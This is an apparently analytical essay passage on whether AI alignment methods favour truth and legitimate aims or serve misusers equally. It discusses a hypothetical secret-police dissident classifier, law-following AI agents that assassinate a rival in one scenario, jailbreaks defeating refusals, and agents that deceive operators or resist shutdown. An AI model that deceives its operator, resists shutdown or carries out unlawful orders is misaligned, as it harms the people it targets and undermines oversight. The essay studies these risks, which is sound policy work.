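Asymmetries in training look more fragile, because an advantage that depends on a side effect will last only until someone has a motive to remove that side effect. Emergent misalignment, for example, is an obstacle for a malicious developer, but inoculation prompting already removes much of it.

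### A secret police that wants the truth

A secret police force values accuracy highly because it wants to know who wrote an anonymous pamphlet, which informants are lying and how many people will come to next week's protest. Suppose that the police in a hypothetical city of 100,000 residents train a model to identify the 100 who are dissidents.

| | Early model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Dissidents flagged, out of 100 | 80 | 80 |
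| Other residents flagged, out of 99,900 | 4,995 | 50 |
| Likelihood ratio | 16 | 1,600 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a dissident | 1.6% | 62% |

The improved model raises the likelihood ratio a hundredfold, so by that measure the research succeeded. It even spares nearly 5,000 people the police had no real interest in. But it also makes the repression practical, because the police can arrest 130 people to catch 80, when they couldn't easily have arrested 5,000.

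A defender of the premise could reply that oppressive governments depend on falsehood, so the truth weakens them. This holds for methods whose results reach the public, such as a fact-checker on every phone. It fails for a forecasting model that only the police can consult, because the police in the example want the truth for themselves and falsehood for everyone else. Two methods with identical success rates can therefore have opposite political effects if different people see their output.

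Training a model to be honest can also make it easier to misuse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider future AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work. They argue that people could hardly use such a system to carry out a catastrophic plan unless it reliably pursued their goals, so the techniques that make it reliable also make it easier to misuse. One of their examples is training for helpfulness and honesty, which makes a model more likely to give a dangerous person correct information. Training it to refuse harmful requests reduces this risk, but users keep finding ways around refusals.

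The risk differs between techniques, partly because they require different access. Anyone who can talk to a model can try a jailbreak. Training on feedback requires permission to adjust the model. Representation engineering requires access to the model's internal activity, because it inserts patterns there to make the model more or less honest. The designers have all of this access. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a government could coerce them, so it isn't enough for the designers to be decent people.

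They also try to rule out misuse through the definition of alignment. Misuse means serving some people at the expense of others, so a system aligned with everyone whose interests matter would have nobody left to exploit. But whoever controls the system can retrain it to serve a smaller group. They are more hopeful about robustness research, which tries to keep a model's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs, because it stabilises goals without choosing them. That hope seems justified for misuse by outsiders but too optimistic for misuse by the owner, since a censor also wants a model whose behaviour nobody can disturb, as Ball and Hackemann's worry about jailbreaks implies.

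### Law-following AI

Methods that favour the truth don't necessarily favour legitimate users, but perhaps developers could design one that favours legitimate aims directly. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed proposal, which concerns AI agents that can act on a computer as well as a human expert could. A law-following agent works loyally for the person who gives it instructions but refuses to break important laws on that person's behalf. An "AI henchman" obeys the law only when breaking it would be bad for that person.

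In one of the invented scenarios in *Law-Following AI*, an American president in 2032 secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election rival. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human officers might have refused, from conscience or fear of prison, but the agents have neither. The article argues that tyrants have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse, and that replacing them with agents like these would remove this protection. It therefore recommends that governments show that an agent follows the law before deploying it in a sensitive post.

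This asymmetry is real because, with the same agent and the same president, a lawful order succeeds and an unlawful one fails. *Law-Following AI* prefers the law to a developer's own ethics as the standard because, in a republic, elected representatives made it. The law also has recognised texts and courts to settle disputes about their meaning, which ethics lacks. The article's cautionary example is Google's Gemini image generator. In 2024 it drew racially diverse German soldiers of 1943, which many critics took as a sign that a company was imposing its politics.

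But unjust governments make law too. The table shows what a strictly law-following agent would do in two imaginary countries.

| Order | Country with a free press | Country that bans criticism of its leader |
|---|---|---|
| Help a journalist publish a critical article | Obeys | Refuses |
| Identify the anonymous author for arrest | Refuses | Obeys |

The same design favours legitimate aims in one country and oppression in the other. *Law-Following AI* acknowledges in its list of open questions that law-following agents in an autocracy may promote "rule by law", block acts of resistance and report dissidents. They could even be worse than human officials, who sometimes overlook violations. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report a related worry about democracies. People tend to resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve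 of, such as traffic laws, and automated compliance could apply rules more strictly than legislators ever expected.

An obvious fix is to make an exception for unjust laws. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) say that a properly aligned system must not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find other cases harder, such as a tax law that mainly hurts a minority too weak to change it through elections. They warn that systems that choose which laws to follow could undermine the equal application of the law and, in time, the rule of law. As one response, they consider using international human rights law as the standard where a country's own law violates it.

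That would help with the secret police, at least in theory, because the agent would refuse to identify the journalist in either country. But somebody still has to decide what human rights law requires in a disputed case, and if the developer decides, the proposal loses much of its advantage over relying on the developer's own ethics. The developer also has to train the agent to follow the chosen law, and a regime that controls the developer can use the same methods to train a henchman and will leave out the human rights exception.

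The proposal is most useful in a country that still has fair laws and a leader who wants to escape them. Someone who wants to become a dictator in a republic usually has to break the law before they can rewrite it, and law-following agents would obstruct that step. But the American president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and *Law-Following AI* leaves open whether agents could lawfully refuse to follow one. If they could not, a president might make a forbidden order acceptable to them by reinterpreting the statute.

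The law of war has dealt with a similar problem for much longer, and the workshop proceedings note that it mostly regulates how states use weapons, not how engineers design them. The International Court of Justice judged the legality of nuclear weapons mainly by the circumstances of their use. The exceptions are weapons such as biological agents, which by their nature cannot spare civilians. Most alignment methods resemble the weapons judged by their use, because they have both good and bad uses and their design doesn't determine which will prevail.

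### Changing what people build

Ranking methods is useful only if researchers can influence which ones are developed. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for using such influence to speed up technologies that reduce risk and slow down those that increase it, which he called differential technological development. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a principle for research funders and regulators in *Differential technology development*. They distinguish technologies that defend against a danger, technologies that make a dangerous technology safer, and low-risk substitutes. Their main precedent is low-emission energy, which governments promoted over alternatives that cause more warming.

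Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives a much older example, the followers of Mo Zi during China's Warring States period. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours, and they developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare so that attacks would fail. The approach has a limit, since a wall protects a cruel ruler's city as well as a kind one's. Defensive technology favours whoever is under attack, which is another kind of asymmetry.

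The principle requires that people can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival relative to other technologies. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible.

If one laboratory doesn't build a method, another often will, but the order in which methods arrive can still matter. Suppose a persuasive system will be ready in 12 months whatever one researcher does, and a tool for checking its claims in 18. If the researcher can bring the tool forward by eight months, people will have it two months before the persuasive system instead of six months after. Others are more likely to build a method if companies will pay for it, as they will for better persuasion and better obedience. A researcher who leaves those fields may therefore hardly slow them, while one who joins a neglected field such as auditing may bring its results forward considerably.

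Predicting a method's effects is the harder requirement. Inoculation prompting, for example, is a safety technique that also helps malicious developers. Writers on technology policy call the general problem the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, people can change a technology's course but don't know its effects, and by the time they know them, changing course is difficult. Sandbrink and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that the principle can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology, when its effects are clear and defences are still worth building. For a new alignment method, though, a guess about its effects needs experimental support.

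### The paired test

The experiment should change the target and keep everything else the same:

1. Choose pairs of targets, one true and one false, that match in subject, length and difficulty. They should also be about equally plausible to the untrained model, because plausibility could otherwise pass for truth.
2. Give both members of each pair the same model, data, computing budget and number of attempts. The people doing the work should try equally hard and, if possible, not know which target is true.
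3. Report both success rates, along with the rates without the method.
4. Repeat the test with an adversary who knows how the method works and earns money only when false targets succeed.
5. Repeat it with a stronger model, while keeping the judge or listener the same.
6. Repeat it with questions chosen by someone who has an interest in the answers.

Researchers can test whether a method favours legitimate aims by replacing the true and false targets with legitimate and illegitimate ones. They then have to say whose standard of legitimacy they are using, and the secret police case shows that they can't leave this to local law.

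The agent score difference in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* is a precedent for the central step. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after hearing a case for it, and the false answer 0.6 after hearing a case for that, the difference is

$$\ln 0.8 - \ln 0.6 \approx 0.29.$$

This is the logarithm of 0.8/0.6, so it behaves like a likelihood ratio, and it is zero if lying pays as well as honesty.

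The benchmark also shows why it isn't enough to measure how often the judge is right. Suppose a judge always believes whatever answer a model chooses to argue for. In a quick check, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer to mathematics problems more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be right equally often. But it would believe a false answer just as readily. Its accuracy would come from the model's existing tendency to argue for correct answers, which the procedure does nothing to preserve.

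Researchers should publish how often a method succeeds in arguing for true claims and how often it succeeds for false ones. A method with rates of 95% and 90% has the same five-point truth advantage as one with rates of 8% and 3%, but a liar would succeed thirty times as often with the first.

The main practical obstacle is sample size. Researchers need about 360 independent trials of each kind to have a four in five chance of detecting a gap between 70% and 60% at the usual 5% significance level, and nearly 1,400 of each kind for a gap between 70% and 65%. A study with 100 questions can reveal a large truth advantage, but it can't show that a method is symmetric.

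### Choosing between two projects

Suppose paired tests show that a broad research project raises the success rate by 20 percentage points for both true and false targets, while a selective project raises it by 12 points for true targets and 2 points for false ones.

Let $s$ be the share of attempts that have true targets, and let $h$ be the harm from one false success, measured against the good from one true success. For every 100 attempts, the net benefits are

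$$\text{broad} = 20s - 20h(1-s), \qquad \text{selective} = 12s - 2h(1-s).$$

The results below are for the case where a false success does as much harm as a true success does good ($h = 1$).

| Share of attempts with true targets | Broad project | Selective project |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +16.0 | +10.6 |
| 75% | +10.0 | +8.5 |
| 65% | +6.0 | +7.1 |
| 50% | 0 | +5.0 |
| 20% | −12.0 | +0.8 |
| 10% | −16.0 | −0.6 |

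The broad project is better when

$$\frac{s}{1-s} > 2.25h,$$

which means above about 69% true targets if $h = 1$, and above about 87% if a false success does three times as much harm as a true one does good. In a setting where nearly everyone has an honest purpose, a researcher who insisted on the selective project would give up a lot of benefit for little protection. With only 10% true targets, neither project is worth doing, because even a strongly asymmetric tool does net harm if almost everybody who picks it up is lying.

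The project can also change the share of true targets. A tool that works well for falsehoods will attract people who want to spread them. The broad project does better than the selective one when 75% of targets are true, but falls behind if it attracts enough of these people to lower the share to 65%. A researcher who estimates $s$ from today's users will therefore tend to overrate symmetric tools.

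The calculation is different when an honest side and a dishonest side compete directly. If both have the broad tool, each gains 20 points and neither gains on the other, but if both have the selective tool, the honest side gains a 10-point lead. If only the honest side has the tool, the broad one is better because it adds 20 points rather than 12. The broad tool is also better for the honest side if the dishonest side already has an equivalent, because it removes the whole 20-point handicap, while the selective tool removes only 12 points of it.

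### The case for symmetric safety work

Alexander accepted symmetric weapons in that last situation, though he warned against mistaking them for a long-term solution. The invented figures are consistent with both points, since the broad tool closes a gap quickly but gives no lasting lead once everyone has it.

A symmetric method isn't necessarily bad. *Asymmetric institution* lists the crowdfunding site Kickstarter as symmetric, along with violence and shouting matches. Kickstarter lets strangers agree to pay for a project only if enough others do too, whatever the project is, and most people would be worse off without it.

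A better argument, specific to AI safety, is that some failures hurt every user, whatever their aims. Neither an honest hospital nor a dishonest advertiser wants an agent that deletes the wrong files, deceives its operator or resists being switched off. Work that makes models do what people ask is symmetric between these users, but it favours all of them over an uncontrolled system. If the main danger is a powerful AI that nobody controls, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it may be, such work can be worth doing even though it would also help a dictator.

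Methods that favour legitimate aims also depend on symmetric ones. *Law-Following AI* describes getting an agent to follow its employer's intentions as value-neutral, and says that nobody yet knows how to do it reliably. Until someone does, an employer who wants a law-abiding agent may still get one that breaks the law. An AI fact-checker is useless if it ignores the instruction to check facts. A funder who refused to support symmetric work would find that many asymmetric projects lacked methods they needed.

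This argument justifies only a limited amount of symmetric work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that partial alignment could produce a system that is controllable enough to misuse but not safe enough to trust. They also distinguish systems that keep the goals they were given from systems that update their goals whenever their owner's goals change. The second kind is easier to correct, but also more useful to an owner who turns to bad purposes. So researchers who make models easier to correct should be able to name the failure they are preventing and explain why it is more likely or more serious than misuse by the people who would do the correcting.

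If a symmetric project passes that test, its value still depends heavily on who gets the result, because it does the most good when honest users have it and others don't. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend outside risk assessments before release, clear liability for harm and identity checks on customers, which they think can reduce misuse without making a loss of control more likely. A company can apply such measures to its customers and a democratic government can apply them to companies, but they wouldn't stop a secret police force that trains its own model.
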